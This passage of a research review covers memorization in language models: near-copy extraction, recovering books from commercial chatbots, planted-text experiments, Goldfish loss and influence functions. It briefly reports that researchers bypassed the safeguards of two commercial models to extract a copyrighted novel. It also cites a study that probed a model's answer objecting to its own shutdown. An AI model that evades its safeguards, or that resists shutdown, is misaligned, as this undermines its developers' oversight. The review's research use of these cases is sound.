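Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore estimated the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many of these continuations to add up their probabilities directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion possibilities. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

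The method adapts beam search to estimate the probability that a model will produce a near copy of a text. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some near copies along the way. The procedure takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

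For the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability rises from 14.3% for the exact text to at least 71.6% for all near copies. Across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the results were:

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

In a test of Llama 2 70B on all of *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of the 4,324 extractable passages passed the threshold only when near copies counted. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero under top-40 sampling. Many of the differences from the original text were as small as a space after a dash.

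Counting near copies also makes a chance match more likely, so the baseline must count them too. The effect is small for passages of this length. For the later book that Cooper and colleagues paired with *The Hunger Games*, counting near copies raised the baseline probability from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶, or by about 3 bits.

### Commercial systems

Outsiders can usually see a commercial system's output but not its token probabilities. Developers also train these systems to refuse some requests for copyrighted text and may filter their output. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023 despite such measures, but they did not try to recover long parts of books.

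In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a book they could recover from each of four systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. They measured the share of the book that each system reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

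This novel was exceptional, as it was with the open models. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10%. However, they recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two of those were in copyright.

The four Harry Potter figures are not a ranking of how much the systems have stored. Each comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose for that system. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it refused. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the percentages do not apply to their successors.

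*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the outputs of fine-tuned commercial models covered up to 85–90% of a book, though this claim is disputed. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's books, then had them write passages of other books from detailed plot summaries. These other books were not in the fine-tuning data, so any long match must come from earlier training. The paper also reports that ordinary versions of the models reproduced very little.

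Cooper argues that the coverage figure is invalid. It counts any match of five words, and five words carry only about 20 bits at 3 bits per token, compared with 150 for the usual 50 tokens. The researchers also generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and pooled the matches, so the outputs for one book contained roughly 100 times as much text as the book. The plot summaries often contained phrases from the original, too. The researchers excluded matches of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but shorter phrases from a summary could still help a model reproduce the text.

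*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes some evidence that the matches are not pure coincidence. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels made *The Handmaid's Tale* about as recoverable as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books did, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Comparisons with unrelated books also gave much lower scores, but a summary of an unrelated book contains no hints about the target. A better control would be a new book by the same author that the models could not have seen, summarized in the same way. Without it, the 85–90% figure is not a usable estimate of what the models had retained. The longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction.

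### Why a failed extraction does not show absence

Whether a passage can be extracted depends on how many bits of information about it are missing from the weights, not on how many the weights hold. If m bits are missing, a program that samples from the model needs about 2ᵐ attempts on average to produce the passage. With 100,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of success if at most about 15 bits are missing. Suppose a passage would take 150 bits to specify if the model had never seen it, and the weights hold 100 of those bits. The program would need about 10¹⁵ attempts, so no realistic test would extract the passage, even though the model had retained two-thirds of the information.

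Better search methods can recover some passages that sampling would miss. When Cooper and colleagues applied the beam search for near copies to *The Da Vinci Code*, it produced exact passages, covering 1.8% of the book, that would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples.

The amount recovered also depends on the length of the prompt. In the study of 200 books, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. To check whether longer prefixes simply make any text easier to predict, the researchers also tested *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice, its coverage stayed at zero with every prefix length. The standard test, which uses 50-token prefixes, had therefore missed most of what the model had retained about *Beloved*.

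Some parts of other training books were not recovered even with 800 tokens. The model may hold little information about them, or a different prompt might recover them. Extraction tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a successful extraction can overstate what one document left behind

A long exact match shows that the weights hold the passage, but the model may have learned it from another document. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but researchers in the study of 200 books extracted text from the model that matched four places in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models they tested had also all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote.

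Slightly altered copies are harder to detect than quotations. They probably explain most of the completions that Liu and colleagues still obtained after deleting the exact sequences from the training data (see the first section). Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, though none occurred verbatim in its training data.

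Cooper and colleagues count a near copy as part of the training data, so on their view these completions are memorization. This is reasonable if the question is whether the model contains the text. Measuring what one document contributed, however, requires comparing models trained with and without it. If both complete the passage equally well, the document added nothing measurable, even if the weights hold 140 bits about its wording. In that case, unintended memorization would be large when measured against a reference model that never saw any version of the text, while counterfactual memorization would be close to zero.

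The same distinction helps interpret the extractions that Morris and colleagues attributed to generalization. They did so because their models completed unseen text about as often as training text. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen text may have included near copies of training text, which the models could have memorized. In their own Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 newer passages contained older text. Removing these 12 raised their strictest estimate of the memorized share of training passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

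Even if near copies explain the completions that Morris and colleagues observed, their finding remains that including a particular passage in the training data made almost no difference, on average, to whether it was extractable. This is expected from the capacity figures. If a model retains only about 2 bits about a typical document, a passage that would otherwise take 150 bits to encode still takes about 148, far too many for extraction.

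## Why are a few documents retained almost whole and most hardly at all?

Repetition accounts for most of the difference. A model can often reproduce a passage that occurred hundreds of times in its training data, while a passage that occurred once usually leaves a trace too faint to detect. The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the model, when the copies appear during training, how predictable the text is, and the training objective. These factors are hard to separate in a finished model, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant texts in the training data.

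### Repetition and model size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained only on the web text, and the other was also trained on planted texts, including book passages, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. Wei and colleagues chose at random how often each planted text would appear, from 0 to 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with them. Because the choice was random, repetition is the only systematic difference between texts with many copies and texts with none.

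The table below shows the chance that a random planted passage had a lower loss than a random passage the model had never seen. Guessing would give 50%. The passages are 1,000 characters long and come from little-read books. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens. The model in the last column saw none of the planted texts, so that column shows how much the figures vary by chance.

| Copies in training | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion, no planted texts |
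|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 55.2% | 49.5% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 73.0% | 54.0% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.9% | 54.5% |

The smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the level the larger one reached with 16. Deeper models also retained slightly more than shallower ones with the same number of parameters.

A passage must be repeated more often in training for a model to reproduce it word for word than for its effect to be detectable. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but the model's ability to continue such passages verbatim began to rise only at 16 copies.

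In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) also controlled for how predictable the text was before training. They scored the predictability of book excerpts using a model trained only on web text, then sorted the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 with similar average scores. Each group appeared a different number of times, from 1 to 128, in the training data of models with 3 billion parameters. They then gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability reached 0.1%, a threshold that is easier to reach over 32 tokens than over the usual 50.

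About 1% of the passages (3,279 of about 337,000) could be extracted from the model with ordinary training. The extraction rate rose with the number of copies, but each additional copy raised it less than the one before. Passages from the start of an excerpt were considerably easier to extract than passages from random positions, so a model can retain some parts of a document better than others.

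Repetition may also explain why models can reproduce a few famous novels almost whole. Wei and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of copies, a book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how well smaller models retained its passages, and only a slight difference in larger models. They had expected models to retain passages from popular books better, because other documents discuss those books. Since they had removed web documents that overlapped with the passages, the result suggests that models retain famous books mainly because other documents repeat their words, and much less because other documents discuss them.

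### Forgetting

The timing of the copies matters as well as their number. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, confining the planted texts to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization, even of texts that had appeared 256 times. A model that saw all the copies in the last quarter retained more than one that saw the same copies spread over the whole run. In snapshots taken during training, memorization rose as copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

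A likely reason is that all documents share the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve predictions of the current text, and nothing in the procedure protects the information they held about earlier text. Training can restore what the network has lost about a passage if that passage appears again, but otherwise the loss continues.

Forgetting may also explain an effect that Wei and colleagues call dilution. The same planted texts left a weaker trace on nearly every test when the models trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 training steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. Suppose each copy adds 10 bits and the network loses half of what it has stored about the text before the next copy arrives. The total can never exceed 20 bits, however many copies there are. With a shorter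 gap, the network might lose only a tenth between copies, and the total could approach 100 bits. Real forgetting need not follow this simple rule, and the longer run also includes more text competing for capacity.

On this evidence, a document seen once, early in a training run of trillions of tokens, should leave almost nothing these tests can detect. This is an extrapolation, because the timing experiments used small models and short runs.

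One result suggests the opposite. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They planted one set of book passages during the first 9 trillion tokens and another during the next 3 trillion. Among the best-remembered 5% of passages, the models recalled the earlier set better. However, one set's text may be more complex than the other's, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the pattern needs further study. Wei and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because they designed it to isolate timing.

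### Is one exposure ever enough?

Models sometimes recite passages that seem to occur only once in their training data. Huang, Yang and Potts argued in 2024 that these cases are misleading, because the passage may follow a template or the model may reconstruct it from similar text elsewhere in the data. Von Arx and Dieudonné agree that verbatim memorization takes many repetitions, at least in models with 3 billion parameters.

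The models of Wei and colleagues allow a test at a somewhat larger scale. In the table above, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% after one copy, barely higher than the 52.2% of the model that never saw the passages. The effect was clearer for other texts. On a more sensitive score, a single copy gave 57% for invented biographies, compared with 50% in the model without planted texts, and 58% for test questions, compared with 51%.

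With 100 billion tokens of training, one copy of a question and its answer also improved accuracy on three tests. This doesn't require much storage. Two of the tests offer a choice of two or four answers, so one or two bits are enough to identify the right one.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves more of a document in the network, because the copies come close together, at the end of training. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples and trained an adapter on the set three times. An identifier that appeared once in the set left an average of 4.5 of its 26.4 bits in the adapter, which makes the correct identifier about 20 times as probable as a random guess. About 22 bits are missing, so a program would still need millions of attempts to produce it.

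One exposure can therefore leave a few bits, but none of these experiments shows that it can store a long passage word for word. This remains an open question for the largest current models, because larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage, and current models can be more than a hundred times the size of those that Wei and colleagues trained.

### How predictable the text is

The less predictable a text is, the more a network has to store before it can reproduce it. Tan and colleagues also planted two-digit codes, which carry 6.6 bits each. After four appearances, the adapter had stored, on average, 5.4 bits of a two-digit code and 18.9 bits of an eight-digit identifier. The code was missing about 1.2 bits, so the model would typically produce it in nearly half of all attempts, while the identifier was missing about 7.5 bits, which corresponds to one attempt in 180. The code was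 therefore far easier to extract, even though the adapter had stored much less information about it.

The same effect can make formulaic documents look strongly memorized. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus reproduced passages more closely when the passages had a less varied vocabulary (a correlation of about −0.5 between variety and recall). The passages with high recall were often tables, recipe lists and contents pages, where knowing the format is often enough to predict the text.

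### What the training objective rewards

Ordinary training always presents a document from left to right. Developers of code assistants often use a variant called fill-in-the-middle, which cuts the document into three parts and moves the middle to the end, so that the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained a second model this way on the same excerpts, with each copy cut at different points.

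Fewer passages could be extracted from this model than from the one trained ordinarily (2,230 compared with 3,279). But the number rose roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, and at 128 repetitions it was higher than with ordinary training. For longer passages, this model needed more repetitions to catch up. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that identical copies lead a model to concentrate probability on one long exact continuation, while copies cut in different places help it recover shorter pieces.

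**Skipping tokens.** The developers of Apertus used a loss that is meant to prevent recitation. The Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. For Apertus, a program skipped about 2% of the tokens, choosing them with a hash, a number calculated from the preceding 50 tokens.

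The program uses a hash to choose which tokens to leave out of training. The same 50 tokens always lead to the same choice, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the program chose afresh for each copy, repeated copies would eventually train the network on every token. To reproduce the passage, the model has to predict the missing tokens from its general knowledge, and one wrong prediction can lead it away from the original. A stretch of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. If each takes 3 bits to fill, the model would reproduce the whole stretch about once in a billion attempts, even if it had stored every other token.

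Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted book passages in the training data, repeating them 1 to 128 times. They then prompted the trained models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. They scored similarity as the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, as a share of the original's length. With 500-token prompts and random sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.175 on passages it had never seen and 0.180 on passages it had seen 128 times. The longest exact match was only about five or six tokens in both cases.

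This is good evidence that the models do not recite the planted passages, but not that they retained little about them. The loss still trains the network on 98% of the tokens, and this test does not measure code lengths, which would show what the network stored about those tokens. The passages do seem to have left a trace in the model's output when it always chose the most probable token. In that output, 31% of the tokens were distinct for passages the model had seen 128 times, compared with 23% for passages it had never seen, although neither output matched the original.

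It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the Goldfish loss, because the experiment did not include a model of the same size trained with the ordinary loss. All the planted passages appeared in the first 12 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, so dilution and forgetting may have contributed.

The loss failed on 22 of 10,672 planted passages, which the models reproduced with a similarity of at least 0.7. All 22 came from canonical works that also occur many times on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens the loss skips, so it can skip different tokens in a web version with different line breaks. Together, the versions train the network on the whole text. The loss is therefore least reliable for famous texts, which circulate in the most versions.

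In supervised fine-tuning, developers provide the correct answers, and each training step directly raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Tan and colleagues compared the two on a model with half a billion parameters, using the same adapter and the same 2,000 prompts. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each prompt and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

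The main task was to read one field from a personnel record in the prompt, and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reached 100% accuracy. The prompt did not contain the planted secrets, so the model could give them only if the adapter had stored them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of those of the eight-digit identifiers, while reinforcement learning stored none of either.

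A secret earns a reward only if the model samples it. The model never produced a correct eight-digit identifier during training, so the rewards carried no information about which one was right. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the set, at most 10 of 1,536 sampled answers were correct. The average code length for these two-digit secrets fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still more than the 6.6 bits needed for a uniform guess among two-digit numbers.

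Reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model produces often. In a second task, three-digit addition, the model answered 77% of the problems correctly before training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised accuracy to about 94%, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, while reinforcement learning stored about 57. A different reward, such as partial credit for each correct digit, might also reveal more about a secret, because the model could learn an identifier one digit at a time.

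### Facts and wording

A model can retain a fact without retaining the wording of any document that states it. Wei and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on biographies of invented people, using either exact copies or paraphrases that stated the same facts. They then asked the model to choose a missing detail from a list, with the rest of the original biography as context. Accuracy was 100% after training on exact copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better for biographies with many repetitions. Varied wording seems to link a fact to the person instead of to specific wording.

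Exact copies can have the opposite effect. After training on them, the models could complete a person's identification number when given the whole preceding biography, but not when given only the name. Paraphrases do not always help either. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did no better than guessing on the originals.

How well a network retains a fact depends on how often the fact appears across all its training documents, whatever the wording. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the accuracy of nanochat, a small open model, with how often each answer occurred in the model's training data. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions with the most frequent answers as on those with the rarest. If thousands of documents state a fact, removing one of them should hardly change the model's accuracy on it.

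How often a fact appears in the training data only partly predicts whether a model will recall it, because some facts are easier to pick out than others. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines frequency with specificity and model size to predict which facts a model will recall. An earlier version, *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), gives the example of company headquarters. A model may recall NVIDIA's more easily than Apple's, even if both facts appear equally often, because the word "Apple" also appears in many unrelated contexts.

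For a fact that links a subject s, such as a company, to an object o, such as a city, the earlier version starts from

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

P(s) and P(o) are the shares of training paragraphs that contain each term, and P(s, o) is the share that contain both. The value rises when the terms often occur together and falls when either is common elsewhere. After taking a logarithm and rescaling to a number M between 0 and 1, the predictor is

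score = M^(1 + 1/Φ)

where Φ is the number of parameters in billions.

The earlier version tested this on 12,468 facts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, frequency alone accounted for 69% of the variation in accuracy, and adding specificity raised this to 84%. Adding model size made almost no difference for that model, but raised the figure from 78% to 84% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues extended the test to 24 models and report that the predictor accounts for more than 70% of the variation in models with over a billion parameters.

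They also report diminishing returns from more data and larger models, and evidence of an upper limit on how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining alone. The formula in the earlier version implies a limit for any fixed set of training data. If M is 0.5, the score is 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.45 for one with 7 billion and 0.495 for one with 70 billion, and can never exceed 0.5. A good fit to models of moderate size does not establish that much larger models would follow the same curve.

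In Li's tests of obscure facts, described in the section on capacity, accuracy rose steadily with size across the open models, with no clear sign of such a ceiling. The two results may be compatible, because the training data also differed between those models. With a fixed collection of documents, larger models may eventually stop recalling more facts, but more mentions of a rare fact would still make it easier to recall.

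## What do influence functions say about a single document?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training document had counted for less. It replaces an experiment that takes much more computation: training the network with and without the document and comparing the results. Both methods measure the document's effect on the model's behavior, which can be close to zero for a text the model can recite and large for a document about which it stores very little.

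### Training with and without the document

Vitaly Feldman defined a score for this comparison in 2019, for networks that assign labels to images. Write S for the training set, xᵢ for one of its images, yᵢ for that image's label and h for the trained network. The score is

memorization of example i = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) after training on S − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) after training on S without example i

The probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. A typical picture of a bee scores close to 0, because a network can recognize it from other pictures of bees. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat labeled "chair". A network answers "chair" only if it was trained on that picture, so the score is close to 1.

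For text, the logarithm of the document's probability takes the place of the chance of a correct label:

memorization of document x = average log₂ p(x) after training with x − average log₂ p(x) after training without x

This is the counterfactual memorization introduced in the first section, measured as a difference in code length. If a letter's average code length is 900 bits under models trained with it and 960 bits under models trained without it, training on the letter shortens its code by 60 bits on average.

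Comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it is not enough, because two training runs on identical data also produce different models. Estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, so doing this separately for 50,000 examples would take about five million. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used only a few thousand by training each network on a random 70% of the examples. Each network is then a "with" model for the examples it was trained on and a "without" model for the rest.

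On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. The images with high scores were a mixture of unusual and mislabeled ones. Removing that 32% lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so some of what the networks had memorized was useful. (The next section discusses Feldman's argument that accurate models need such memorization.)

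Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training image helped with other images. They found 1,462 test images for which a single training image of the same class raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had so large an effect.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to text, using models of about 112 million parameters trained 60 times on the same data. For 85% of the news articles, the score never rose above 0.2, meaning that training on the article improved the share of correctly predicted tokens by at most 20 percentage points. Only 0.5% of the articles always stayed below 0.1. Developers usually train large models on most documents far fewer times, so typical scores for those models should be lower.

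These scores count correct predictions, not bits. If a token's probability rises from 1% to 30% but another token remains more probable, accuracy does not change, even though the token's code becomes almost 5 bits shorter.

### A shortcut from calculus

Training hundreds of versions of a large model is impractical. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a technique from statistics that needs only one trained model.

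Let θ stand for all the weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and N for the number of documents. Training tries to minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Suppose training has reached the minimum of J, θ*, where the slope is zero in every direction. If we then reduce the weight of one document z by a small amount ε, the quantity to minimize becomes J(θ) − εL(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N removes the document completely. The slope at θ* is now −εg, where g is the gradient of L(z, θ) at θ*. The gradient contains one number for each network weight, showing how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases.

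Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies. With a single weight, it divides the slope by the curvature and moves that far downhill. With many weights, the curvature is a table called the Hessian, H, which shows how the slope for each weight changes as each other weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, takes the place of division. With ε = 1/N, one Newton step gives

weights without z − θ* ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹g

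(Strictly, the step should use the curvature of the new objective, but one document among many hardly changes it.)

To find the effect on some measurement f, such as the loss on a test question, multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of f to that weight and add up the results:

f without z − f with z ≈ (1/N) × ∇fᵀH⁻¹g

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and ᵀ marks the dot product. If f is a loss, a positive result means the document helped reduce it. If f is the total loss on z itself, the formula becomes (1/N) × gᵀH⁻¹g and estimates how much longer the document's code would be if the network had been trained without it. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

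The formula works well in simple cases. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on each of 100 numbers xᵢ is ½(θ − xᵢ)². The best weight is the mean of the numbers, say 5. For a data point of 15, g is 5 − 15 = −10 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the point changes the weight by −0.1. The mean of the other 99 numbers is 485/99, or about 4.899, so the actual change is about −0.101.

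### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of most deep networks. Their loss has many minima, so the final weights depend on the initial ones, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. The curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, in which case the step is undefined or goes the wrong way. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and add a small positive number, called damping, to each entry on its diagonal.

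In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining. They trained five networks on images of handwritten digits, removed training examples one at a time and retrained from scratch. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, so the estimates were nearly useless for predicting the effect of retraining without an example.

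However, the same estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. To calculate it, a program starts from the finished model and adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the chosen example, while penalizing large changes to the weights and changes to the model's predictions on the training data (measured by the Bregman divergence). An influence function therefore estimates how the finished model would respond to a small push away from a document, rather than what a model trained without it would be like. Most of the gap between the two came from the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The single Newton step and numerical errors contributed much less.

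In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret influence functions more favorably. Because training is random, removing a document changes the distribution of models that training could produce. They prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate this change after long enough training, even if the loss has many minima.

They also show that the average effect can be misleading. In a small regression task, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. A score based on averages would rate that data point as unimportant.

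### Scaling up to language models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 3 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to a model of that size using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million each, plus one correction for each weight. The computationally intensive multiplication by the inverse Hessian is also needed only once for each question about the model's behavior. Each training document then requires only its own gradient and one round of multiplying and adding.

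Grosse and colleagues found that a few training sequences had much more influence on an output than the rest, but that the total influence was spread over many sequences. They concluded that typical outputs do not come from memorizing a handful of documents. In larger models, the influential sequences resembled the output in more abstract ways. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay.

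The study checked its estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining, and it searched only part of the training data, so it is better evidence about broad patterns than about the effect of any one document.

### Do the scores identify the right documents?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring text contains what a model learned from it. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern or related to a given fact. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, since those answers depended on the removed sentences. They then scored a sample of about five million sentences by how much more each one supported the right answer than a wrong one.

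For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30%, while BM25, a standard search method that matches words, reached 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact linked, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, and some may have helped the model.

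These results come from a single training run in each setting. They cover only how sentences are ranked, so a method could pass this test even if every score were wrong by a factor of ten.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, checked the effects by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that showed the pattern directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. The retrained models lost more accuracy on the pattern than models trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for all 15 patterns and all five models they started from, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

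Influence functions can therefore find groups of sentences that matter. But 12 points divided among 60,000 sentences is 0.0002 points each, far too little to detect by removing one sentence. Testing individual removals takes a lot of training even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) trained the smallest GPT-2 model 2,550 times to check just 50 training examples. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing.

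### Ten copies of the same text

Suppose a passage contains 150 bits of information that a model cannot predict from the rest of its training data, and each copy in training halves the number of bits still missing. About 0.29 bits are missing after nine copies and 0.15 after ten. The model has then stored the passage almost perfectly, but removing one of the ten copies would lose only about 0.15 bits. The ten copies' influence scores therefore add up to about 1.5 bits, about a hundredth of what the model has stored about the passage.

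The method of training on random subsets gives a different answer, because most of the other copies may be missing too:

| Comparison | Bits attributed |
|---|---|
| Remove one copy and keep the other nine | 0.15 |
| Add one copy to a random 70% of the data | 1.6 |
| Add one copy to a random 25% of the data | 22.5 |
| Remove all ten copies together | 149.9 |

A document's score therefore depends on what else is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the news articles with near copies, scores tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Extraction, by contrast, becomes easier with more copies, as the previous section described.

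Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, observed both effects in the same models. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of a set of records. The set contained 1,000 unique questions with answers, plus 100 further questions that each appeared with five slightly different versions of the answer. Including a record in training lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 for unique records but only 0.50 for near copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near copies much more closely, averaging 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

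The experiment probably understates the problem. When one version was left out, the training data still included an average of only two of the other four. A true leave-one-out test would keep all four, which would shrink the score further.

Comparing the influence of every record on a given text reveals near copies of it. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near copies. In a collection of small photographs, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose near duplicate influenced it as much as it influenced itself (0.668 in both cases).

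One remedy is to remove all the copies as a group, but that requires finding them, including any that state the same content in other words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that influence methods get worse at this as the number of documents stating the same fact grows. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, about 45% of its top 50 were right. For TRAK, another influence method, the figure fell from about 90% to below 10%.

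Triantafillou and colleagues draw a related distinction between undoing the effect of particular documents and removing what those documents contain.

### A small score is not an upper limit

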